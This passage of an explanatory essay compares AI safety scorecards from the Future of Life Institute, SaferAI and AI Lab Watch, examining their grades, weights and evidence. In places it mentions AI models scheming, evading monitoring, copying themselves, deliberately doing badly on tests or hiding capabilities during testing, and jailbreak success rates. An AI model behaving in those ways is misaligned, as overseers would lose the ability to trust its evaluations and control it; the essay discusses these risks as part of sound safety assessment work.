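Lower in the ranking, xAI finished below Z.ai and Alibaba, even though it has published a safety framework and beat both companies in risk assessment and safety frameworks. It ranked lower mainly because it failed on current harms, where they each got a C-. Its overall score fell from the 1.17 it received in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation, so their small lead over xAI is weak evidence of how much care they take voluntarily.

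Mistral came last. The reviewers considered it the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI, even though it is based in the European Union, which has stricter AI laws than the United States.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The panel particularly criticized the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. Anthropic would now only consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer said that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". If every company can relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

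One argument for these conditions is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and if they carry on, the world may be no safer. By late June, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they support having the option to slow down or pause, as long as other leading companies, including those in China, do the same under terms everyone can verify. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The panel wants companies to commit to pausing regardless of what others do. In the institute's summary of the results, Russell accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

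Anthropic nevertheless has the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. The reviewers found its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk levels, a named officer responsible for it and outside review of its risk reports. A company can therefore weaken its most important promise and still lead the domain if the rest of its framework is better than its competitors'. Whether that is fair depends on how much the promise was worth, since a unilateral pause would be very expensive and a company might have abandoned the promise anyway.

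### How well the index captures current harms

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are collections of benchmarks, which are standardized tests of the models themselves. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests on problems such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts that break government rules or company policies, and models score higher when they refuse more of them. TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. The fourth collection, from an American non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, includes a test of whether models lie under pressure.

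The top model varied across the four benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen led HELM Safety with 0.98 out of 1, Z.ai's GLM led AIR-Bench with 0.94, and Anthropic's Claude led the other two. Mistral came last on all four. The institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark, so the reviewers graded Meta without them.

xAI's Grok matched Google DeepMind's Gemini on three of the four benchmarks and beat it on the fourth. But Google DeepMind got a C for current harms and xAI an F. The reviewers failed xAI after reports that people had used Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children, on a massive scale. Researchers cited in the grading sheet estimated about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. None of the benchmark scores gives any hint of this.

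The Future of Life Institute describes benchmark performance as a floor and acknowledges that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the true harm. It lists harms that are hard to measure or to attribute to one company: psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, people's growing dependence on AI for their thinking, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental damage. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

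Incident counts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's entry in the sheet is long and includes lawsuits over deaths and two mass shootings, but ChatGPT has a huge number of users, and many of the claims are allegations no court has ruled on. Much of Google DeepMind's entry is about Character.AI, a separate company whose chatbot allegedly encouraged a 14-year-old to kill himself. His mother's lawsuit called Google a co-creator of the product because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google said that Character.AI designed and managed its own models. Mistral's only listed incident is the theft of its code by hackers. A short record may mean a safer product, or just fewer users and less press coverage.

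The reviewers' treatment of military work seems uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024, and xAI and Mistral seek defense contracts. Yet according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticized a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and the American military was still investigating when the institute finished the sheet. The reviewers also credited Anthropic for limiting Claude's use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reviewers' comments include no similar assessment of OpenAI's or xAI's Pentagon contracts, so it is hard to know whether the contracts affected those companies' grades.

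### For and against expert grading

xAI's F is a good argument for using experts. Under a checklist with equal weights, the Grok images would have counted for one indicator out of nine, and decent benchmark scores could have made up for them. The reviewers could decide that the images mattered more than all the benchmarks together. A checklist could include a special rule for such cases, but its designers would have to anticipate them.

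Experts can also tell when a company has met a requirement only on paper. Some companies without a safety framework got a little credit for signing voluntary safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". A yes-or-no question about signing would have given them the full point. The experts' judgment makes the index harder to game, because a company can't raise its grade just by working through a list of easy improvements.

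The main objection is that readers can't reconstruct a grade. They can read the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but they can't see how much weight each reviewer gave to each piece of evidence. An F for a company that publishes nothing is easy to understand, but it is much harder to say why OpenAI got a C+ for its safety framework and Google DeepMind a C, or what either would have to do to get a B. The institute gives each company recommendations, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leadership to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, but nobody can tell how much following them would raise the grade.

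Reviewers may also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. On governance, staff found very little information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers thought there was not much to evaluate, while others noted there were also no reports of these companies punishing whistleblowers. All three failed, so the stricter view presumably prevailed, but readers can't tell from the published grades how close the decision was.

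Readers also can't easily tell whether mistakes in the evidence affected the grades. The institute praises Meta for a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and says it covers catastrophic risks. The grading sheet lists the program as restricted to privacy and security issues. The report also names OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, although the sheet records that Meta finished such testing before broad internal use. In the HELM Safety results, Gemini has a zero on one of the five tests, perhaps because the test failed to run properly. Its average of 0.87 is correct only if the zero is excluded, and including it would give 0.70. If the grades came from a published formula, anyone could correct such an entry and recalculate them, but only the reviewers know whether they relied on it.

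The reviewers' general views also affect the grades, as the Future of Life Institute accepts. In the institute's summary, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous", and several other panel members have long warned about advanced AI. Experts who consider a loss of control unlikely would probably grade existential safety more generously, or might question whether it deserves its own domain. A formula would still involve this kind of judgement, since somebody has to choose the indicators and weights, but readers could see those choices.

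The institute could address much of this without giving up expert grading. It already publishes the evidence, so skeptical readers can grade the companies themselves. If it also released the individual grades without names, readers could see where the reviewers agreed and where a single harsh or lenient grade moved the average. But each domain has only a few reviewers, so readers might identify some of them from their comments, which could make reviewers less willing to grade frankly.

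## SaferAI's ratings: scoring what safety frameworks commit companies to do

SaferAI explains its scores in more detail than the Future of Life Institute does. For each indicator and each company, it publishes a score, the relevant quotes from the company's safety framework, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can see which sentences SaferAI relied on. The ratings cover 65 indicators for each of twelve companies, a total of 780 scores with more than 100,000 words of explanation.

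SaferAI first released ratings under this system in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues published their paper on twelve companies that December and revised it in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, so some of the paper's scores may no longer match those on SaferAI's website.

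Anthropic's score is the most likely to have changed, because SaferAI's paper scored version 2.2 of the company's policy, before Anthropic (2026) announced a new one in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. It is unclear whether SaferAI's July update covers the new policy.

The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, which also uses SaferAI's indicators. Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026. On SaferAI's indicators, the new policy would probably lose marks because Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally. It might gain some for a new section on outside reviews of its risk reports, which covers how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get.

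### A standard from older industries

SaferAI wrote its own standard before rating companies against it. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies' policies often lack the rigor of other high-risk industries. Their framework combines established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. In an earlier post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for not explicitly referring to risk management practices that other industries had refined for decades.

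The standard has four domains, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out step by step how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and the thresholds that follow from it. Risk treatment covers safeguards, including security against theft, protection against misuse and measures to keep a model under human control. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

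The second domain relies on three terms from risk management. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how high the risk is, usually how capable a model is at something dangerous. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Companies would measure both kinds of key indicator themselves, unlike the 65 indicators on SaferAI's list.

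Suppose, using illustrative figures from Stelling and colleagues, that a company accepts at most a 1% chance per year that its models cause more than $500 million in economic damage. Its key risk indicator could be a model's results on hacking challenges, with a threshold at professional level. Its key control indicator could be the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) that succeed, with a threshold of 1%.

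Once a model can hack as well as a professional, the company has to get the jailbreak success rate below 1% before it continues developing or deploying the model. If testers still succeed 5% of the time, it has to stop until the safeguards improve. It also has to explain why 1% is low enough to keep the damage within its tolerance.

Even the better frameworks tend to be strong on one half of this pair and weak on the other. OpenAI has a fairly precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI doesn't state how much security would be enough, and it scored 10% on that indicator.

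Google DeepMind, by contrast, scored 75% for linking its capability thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization, but 25% for the thresholds themselves, which are vaguer. No company showed convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

### How a sentence becomes a score

One researcher scored the first three domains and another scored governance. Two others then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency across companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected indicators.

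The scale has seven possible scores. The gaps between them are smaller at either end because the researchers wanted to distinguish a company that barely mentions a practice from one that never mentions it.

| Score | What the framework contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice | All twelve companies, on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference |
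| 10% | A minimal reference | Google DeepMind, on defining its risk tolerance |
| 25% | Some information but few details | Anthropic, on outside checks that its security is sufficient |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps | xAI, on defining its risk tolerance |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps | Meta, on defining its risk tolerance |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail | OpenAI, on having a committee that advises on risk |
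| 100% | An exemplary approach | Anthropic, on how often it tests its models |

Three of these examples come from the same indicator, which covers whether a company defines its risk tolerance at least in words. In its checklist, SaferAI asks companies to state the maximum risk they accept in each area. They can express this as economic damage for hacking and deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario.

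For each area it covers, Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave this 75%.

Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as the points where a model poses a "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining either term. It calls its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, only exploratory and says "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". SaferAI gave the company 10%.

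Meta clearly did better here, since a reader can at least tell what it is trying to prevent. It is less clear that Meta deserved 75%, because "widespread" damage could mean almost any amount. xAI gave figures, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but scored 50% because they apply only to misuse, not to loss of control. SaferAI evidently considered it more important to cover every area than to be precise about some of them.

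SaferAI weights each indicator by how important it thinks the indicator is, and no single one changes the total score much. Under the mid-2025 weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance is worth just under 1% of the total, and putting numbers on most of the danger thresholds is worth about 2%.

### The price of "may"

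SaferAI gives companies less credit for writing that they "may" do something than for writing that they "will". Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the assessment, which shows how much this difference in wording can matter.

xAI's February 2025 draft safety framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The August version says only that xAI may share unredacted documents with such experts and may notify law enforcement. The August version lost marks on several indicators.

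Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that oversee it, while the new version refers to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The new one refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Both changes lowered the company's scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons for such edits, but neither company explained them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether each company had learned something or was loosening its commitments.

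But SaferAI seems to apply this rule unevenly. One indicator scores whether a company will stop development when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its highest danger level, while xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Both scored 50%. OpenAI lost marks for not covering the withdrawal of models it has already released, but its promise is still much firmer than xAI's.

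Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards is also odd. The company lost marks because it had promised to update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) but later said only that it may update them. It still scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies, because it referred to such monitoring most explicitly.

### The results for twelve companies

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
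|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
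| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, although neither reaches 50% in any domain. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance. Its policy lets staff report violations anonymously and rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI is better at identifying risks, partly because it splits loss of control into separate problems, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests.

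G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped write. Google DeepMind did better than Meta on safeguards but worse in the other three domains.

Some companies with low overall scores do best on a particular subject. Amazon scored only 18% overall but has the highest score for security measures, 74%. Its framework spends nearly three pages on security and specifies the encryption standards the company uses. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. On 24 of the 65 indicators, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

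Cohere probably ranked last partly because it has a different view of what a safety framework is for. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields of use and do not focus only on catastrophes. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers the research on those dangers immature. SaferAI gave it no more than 10% for explaining what it left out. Cohere's reasoning may be wrong, but most of the other companies gave no reason for what they left out.

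### What almost every framework lacks

No company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Eight companies scored 0% on this and the other four scored 10%. Most frameworks cover only two to four familiar areas, such as hacking and biological weapons.

A company could look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm without working from a list of known harms. Researchers have published methods for this. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find and add new categories of risk, but the company later dropped that effort. So a lack of ideas can't fully explain the gap. Meta comes closest to filling it, with a plan to add new risk areas if it discovers them while monitoring its released models.

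Companies are also vague about how much risk they accept. Across all the indicators on setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22%. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether its tolerance is closer to a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster or a one-in-a-million chance. None of the twelve companies describes a proper process for choosing a tolerance.

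Measures against loss of control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly describe research they hope will succeed. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches" to the most worrying models, and Anthropic promises to develop a positive argument for safety without saying how. These statements may accurately describe the state of the science, but they are too vague for outsiders to check.

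Oversight independent of the decision-makers is also rare. Only Anthropic has a senior executive whose main job resembles a risk officer's, and it is unclear whether that person is supposed to make the decisions or challenge them. OpenAI and Naver are the only companies with a board committee clearly responsible for AI risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can challenge management, but management can decide without it. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

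In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that even updated frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes the final decision.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates the "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each indicator and combining these scores with the usual weights. A company that matched the best score on every indicator would score 51% overall, almost three times the median of 18% and well above Anthropic's 34%.

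This is SaferAI's best evidence that companies could do more now, because every commitment that counts toward the ceiling already appears in some company's framework.

But the ceiling only shows that at least one company was willing to write down each commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading five may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. A company whose models never reach a danger threshold can promise strict measures without having to carry them out. One company also might not be able to adopt all these practices together, and practices that suit Amazon may not suit Magic, a much smaller developer.

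The overall figure of 51% looks slightly too low. It is the average of the four domain ceilings, and the paper gives the peer ceiling for risk analysis as 28%, which is OpenAI's own score. That could only be right if OpenAI had the best score on every indicator in the domain, but Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, and G42 scored 90% on security thresholds to OpenAI's 10%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the ceiling as 30%. The correction strengthens SaferAI's argument a little, although it also means that the gap between typical and best practice in risk analysis is larger than the paper reports.

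### Is the standard fair to a young industry?

Aviation and nuclear power built their safety rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents, while Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. AI companies were almost bound to score badly when judged by the same standards, so a median of 18% doesn't prove they are careless. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural in a new field, and they call their benchmark aspirational.

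They chose it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also doubt that AI companies can safely learn the way older industries did. An AI-assisted biological attack could be irreversible, and dangerous capabilities might appear before anyone has suitable safeguards. During testing, a model could hide what it can do. Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry.

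This is a good argument for planning ahead, but it doesn't show that every tool from the older industries will work. Engineers can use records of many flights to estimate how often an aircraft part fails. Nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI, so a company that announced a 1% risk might be guessing. Even a guess could be useful, though, because outsiders would notice if the company later raised it to 3%.

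The standard is fairest on governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer, set up a board committee or hire an internal auditor without new science, and banks have done so for years. The peer ceiling for governance is 75% and the median is 20%, so companies mostly seem not to have adopted practices that already exist. In risk analysis, even the best practice is poor, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A low governance score is therefore better evidence of a company's choices than a low risk analysis score, but SaferAI weights the two domains equally.

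SaferAI made some allowances for the industry. When it introduced its standard on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it had not yet made the standard "fully adequate" because it wanted people in AI to find it readable. It also wanted companies to do most of the work before the final training run, so they could manage risks while developing the model's capabilities.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also compares companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, looking for gaps and conflicts. It warns that people often leave the relationship between the two implicit or use it to promote their own proposals. SaferAI makes the relationship explicit, but it also promotes its own proposal, since it wrote the version of the standard it applies.

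The preference for firm promises is harder to defend than the choice of industries, as Anthropic's old pledge to pause illustrates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, argues for honesty over commitments that a company won't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. Readers could easily think the company was bound by its pledge when it wasn't.

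If so, the old policy looked firmer than it was. SaferAI did notice the escape clause, and it criticizes Meta and Google DeepMind for similar clauses, which could weaken standards at every company. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues respond that the value of flexible wording depends on what a framework is for. It helps a company that is still learning how to manage its risks and needs room to change its approach, but not regulators or members of the public who want to know in advance what the company will do. The researchers conclude that current frameworks work better for learning than for accountability.

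California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives a cautious developer a good reason to change "will" to "may" in it. SaferAI would then lower the developer's score, even if its practices had not changed.

Outside audits are a partial solution, because an auditor can check what a company does even if it promises little in public. SaferAI gives credit for such audits on some indicators. But only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, and Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures had made its models safer.

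## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's weighted list of safety actions

AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for what they were doing or preparing to do, as well as for the kind of written promises that SaferAI rates. In September 2025, Stein-Perlman added a notice to the site saying that he had stopped maintaining it and might return to it or hand it over to someone else. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have taken it over, so its scores describe the companies as they were in mid-2025.

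### The versions of 2024 and 2025

The first version went online on 30 April 2024, according to the *Frontier AI Companies* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum. It gave points for specific measures in areas such as deployment, training, security and internal governance. Readers soon pointed out that some of the measures made sense only for models much more dangerous than those of 2024, so a sensible company might not have taken them yet. Stein-Perlman agreed that companies should sometimes get credit for being ready to act. One reader replied that a company might then earn points just by saying it would do something later.

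The May 2025 version completely replaced this one. Four of its seven domains concern whether a company is preparing or planning for more capable models. This focus is fairer to companies whose current models pose little risk, but it makes scoring harder because outsiders can usually see a working safeguard more easily than preparations for one.

### The seven domains and their scores

The table shows the scores as of 13 July 2025.

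| Domain | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
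| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic got almost 80% of its total score from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, extreme security and planning. No company scored above 12% on scheming, misuse or extreme security, which together make up 45% of the total weight. Overall scores were therefore low partly because the whole industry had barely begun work in these areas.

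Scheming has a large weight because Stein-Perlman's main worry is that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He is particularly concerned about models that a company uses for its own research, because they may have access to its computers and model weights. He wants companies to monitor these models and test whether the monitoring would work against a model trying to evade it. If a company catches a model scheming, he thinks it should tell everyone, then pause or at least restrict the model's use.

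xAI earned most of its 3% by sharing information about risks, where it scored more than twice as high as Google DeepMind. It got almost nothing for risk assessment. Stein-Perlman had noted in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that xAI did not test its models for dangerous capabilities at all, though it said it planned to.

The copy of the site with the closing notice has slightly different scores. For example, Meta and xAI are up from 1% to 6% on risk assessment, and OpenAI is up from 5% to 9% on misuse prevention. These changes are too small to affect the order of the leading companies.

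### Preparing for extreme security

The extreme security domain covers whether a company is preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable attackers, such as the hacking agencies of major powers. Stein-Perlman thinks companies will need this protection by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research.

He explained why in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* (2024). Someone who stole such a model could use it to build better ones, so the developer would quickly lose its lead and could no longer slow down for safety without falling behind. Governments would also find it harder to agree on limits once many groups had the model.

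Stein-Perlman doesn't ask companies to operate at this level of security yet, because it is very expensive and not yet necessary. He wants them to be able to switch to it within about three months. His example of a reasonable maximum is $10 billion to set it up, another $10 billion a year to run it and a 75% slowdown in research.

In his view, a company should start by writing a roadmap and publicly explaining its security goals. It might also publish evidence that outsiders can check, such as a redacted summary from experts it hired to try to break in. The security work should begin with physical projects, such as building or refitting data centers, because AI will probably help with much of the rest later. He thought companies might need to be ready before 2027.

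Companies' published plans fell well short of this. RAND's scale of security levels goes up to SL5, but AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind recommended at most SL4 and gave no details on how it would get there. Anthropic said it would eventually protect its weights from theft by states but had not specified how. Its standard at the time made exceptions for state programs that specifically targeted it and for some insiders. OpenAI's standard was so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company met it, and Stein-Perlman guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better.

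This fits the scores of 5%, 3% and 0%. SaferAI rewarded Google DeepMind for linking its danger thresholds to RAND's levels, but Stein-Perlman also cared whether those levels were high enough and whether the company was on track to reach them.

The scores may still be a little harsh. Stein-Perlman says that a company can't easily demonstrate how secure it is, so one that was preparing well in secret would look much like one that was doing nothing. He also thinks no company will adopt SL5 alone, because it would fall behind its competitors. But the domain only covers preparation, and a company could publish a general roadmap without telling attackers much.

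### Two reasons for a weight

Stein-Perlman weighted each indicator and domain by its current importance for safety and by its "signal", meaning how much an outsider could learn from it. If companies almost never reveal whether they have taken an action, giving it a large weight would make their totals depend heavily on guesswork, even if the action would greatly reduce risk.

This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, but each weight combines a judgment about how much a domain matters with one about how much of it outsiders can see. Planning, for instance, has a weight of only 6%, although Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that companies needed a clear plan for what to do once they had built AI that could replace top human scientists. Readers can't tell from the weight whether he thought planning mattered less than the other domains or weighted it low because outsiders see so little of these plans.

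Risk assessment has the largest weight, but in the comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published two weeks after the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities might not "really matter". He didn't expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on which models they trained and released. The domain's weight may therefore be due in large part to signal, since companies publish long reports on their tests.

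Some of the weights also depend on views that other experts might not share. In 2024, Stein-Perlman was unsure whether preventing misuse was worth doing, because he thought misuse could have good indirect effects. Misuse prevention still makes up 12% of the total, but someone mainly worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons would probably give it more weight.

### What does 27% mean?

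Stein-Perlman told readers of AI Lab Watch that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When Stein-Perlman announced the new version, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, asked him why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

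In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman replied to Hatfield-Dodds that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He said they conveyed a lot of information that a more cautious presentation would lose, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without making them less useful. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of text, usually where companies differed most or where scores were especially high or low.

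Neither reply answers Lindström's question. A percentage is probably best understood as the share of the available points that Stein-Perlman thought a company deserved, using his list and weights. Anthropic's 27% doesn't mean it was 27% safe or had done 27% of the necessary work. Even 100% wouldn't show that a company was safe, because the list leaves out things that are hard to measure.

Habryka's defense works well for the individual domain scores, which lead readers to the evidence, but less well for the totals, which mostly encourage ranking the companies.

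Stein-Perlman was more cautious about judging companies' honesty. In *New page* (2024), he announced a collection of incidents that cast doubt on their integrity. He had wanted to compare the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments. He also warned that it was easy to read too much into the length of a company's section. He kept a separate list of companies' commitments, which AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* (2024) describes as unconnected to the scorecard.

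### AI Safety Claims

On the day he announced the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman introduced a second website, AI Safety Claims. It examined whether companies' own tests supported their claims about the dangers of their models. He thought it was about the only analysis of its kind.

He put his conclusion in the title of a June 2025 AI Lab Watch post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. "Evals", or evaluations, test what a model can do. In the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published, the models often seemed to perform well, but the companies concluded that they weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining why.

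OpenAI's report on its model o3, for example, included four tests of the model's biological knowledge and ability to solve problems in laboratory work. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. But OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed its mind.

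This doesn't prove that o3 was dangerous, because a model can beat experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. One commenter similarly defended high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. But if OpenAI was relying on an argument like this, it could have said so in its report.

Stein-Perlman also thought companies underestimated their models because of poor elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Meta had concluded from its models' low scores on hacking tests that they were unlikely to be disruptive. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous, but the original tests couldn't have shown this.

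He described his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that serious mistakes happen, but not how common they are. A separate study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared recent reports with the STREAM framework and recommended more transparency where reporting was limited.

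By late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They now relied on filters to block harmful answers and on security to stop extremists from stealing the weights. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, but it doesn't show that he was right about the older models, because the models had improved in the meantime.

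### The advantages and drawbacks of a single author

AI Safety Claims shows how closely one knowledgeable person can examine companies' results. Stein-Perlman noticed, for example, that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts. A yes-or-no question about whether a company publishes its results would not reveal this.

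He could also work quickly. His first analysis for AI Safety Claims covered Claude 3.7 because he hadn't yet got to Claude 4, but he published his criticism of the Claude 4 report within two weeks. The Stanford team needed a year for its 2025 edition. Because he scored every company in every domain himself, differences between companies are less likely to come from one reviewer being stricter than another.

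But scores can be consistent and still wrong, and AI Lab Watch, unlike the Stanford index, had no second scorer to catch mistakes. Stein-Perlman got feedback from friends and readers, and after one exchange in 2024 he admitted that part of the site contradicted his own principle for giving credit. Still, readers could comment only on scores he had already published, and most had probably read fewer company documents than he had.

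The site also depended on one person. Stein-Perlman looked for an institution to host it in 2024, and the site stopped when he quit working on it. The timing was unfortunate, because companies had just begun to rely on safeguards instead of claiming that their models weren't dangerous. He had based the weights partly on what was important for safety at the time, and the companies' change was a good reason to raise the weights on misuse prevention and security. Anyone who took over the site now would have to reconsider the weights as well as update the scores.

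## How evidence becomes a total score

Stein-Perlman published his weights. The other three teams also had to decide how to combine dozens of small judgments into one result for each company, and those decisions can change the ranking even when the evidence is the same.

### The four formulas

In the table below, T is a company's total score, D is its score in one domain, and W is that domain's weight in the total. Within a domain, s is an indicator's score and w is its weight. A reviewer's grade, converted into a number, is g. Σ means "add up", and each set of weights adds up to 1.

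| Scorecard | Domain score | Total |
|---|---|---|
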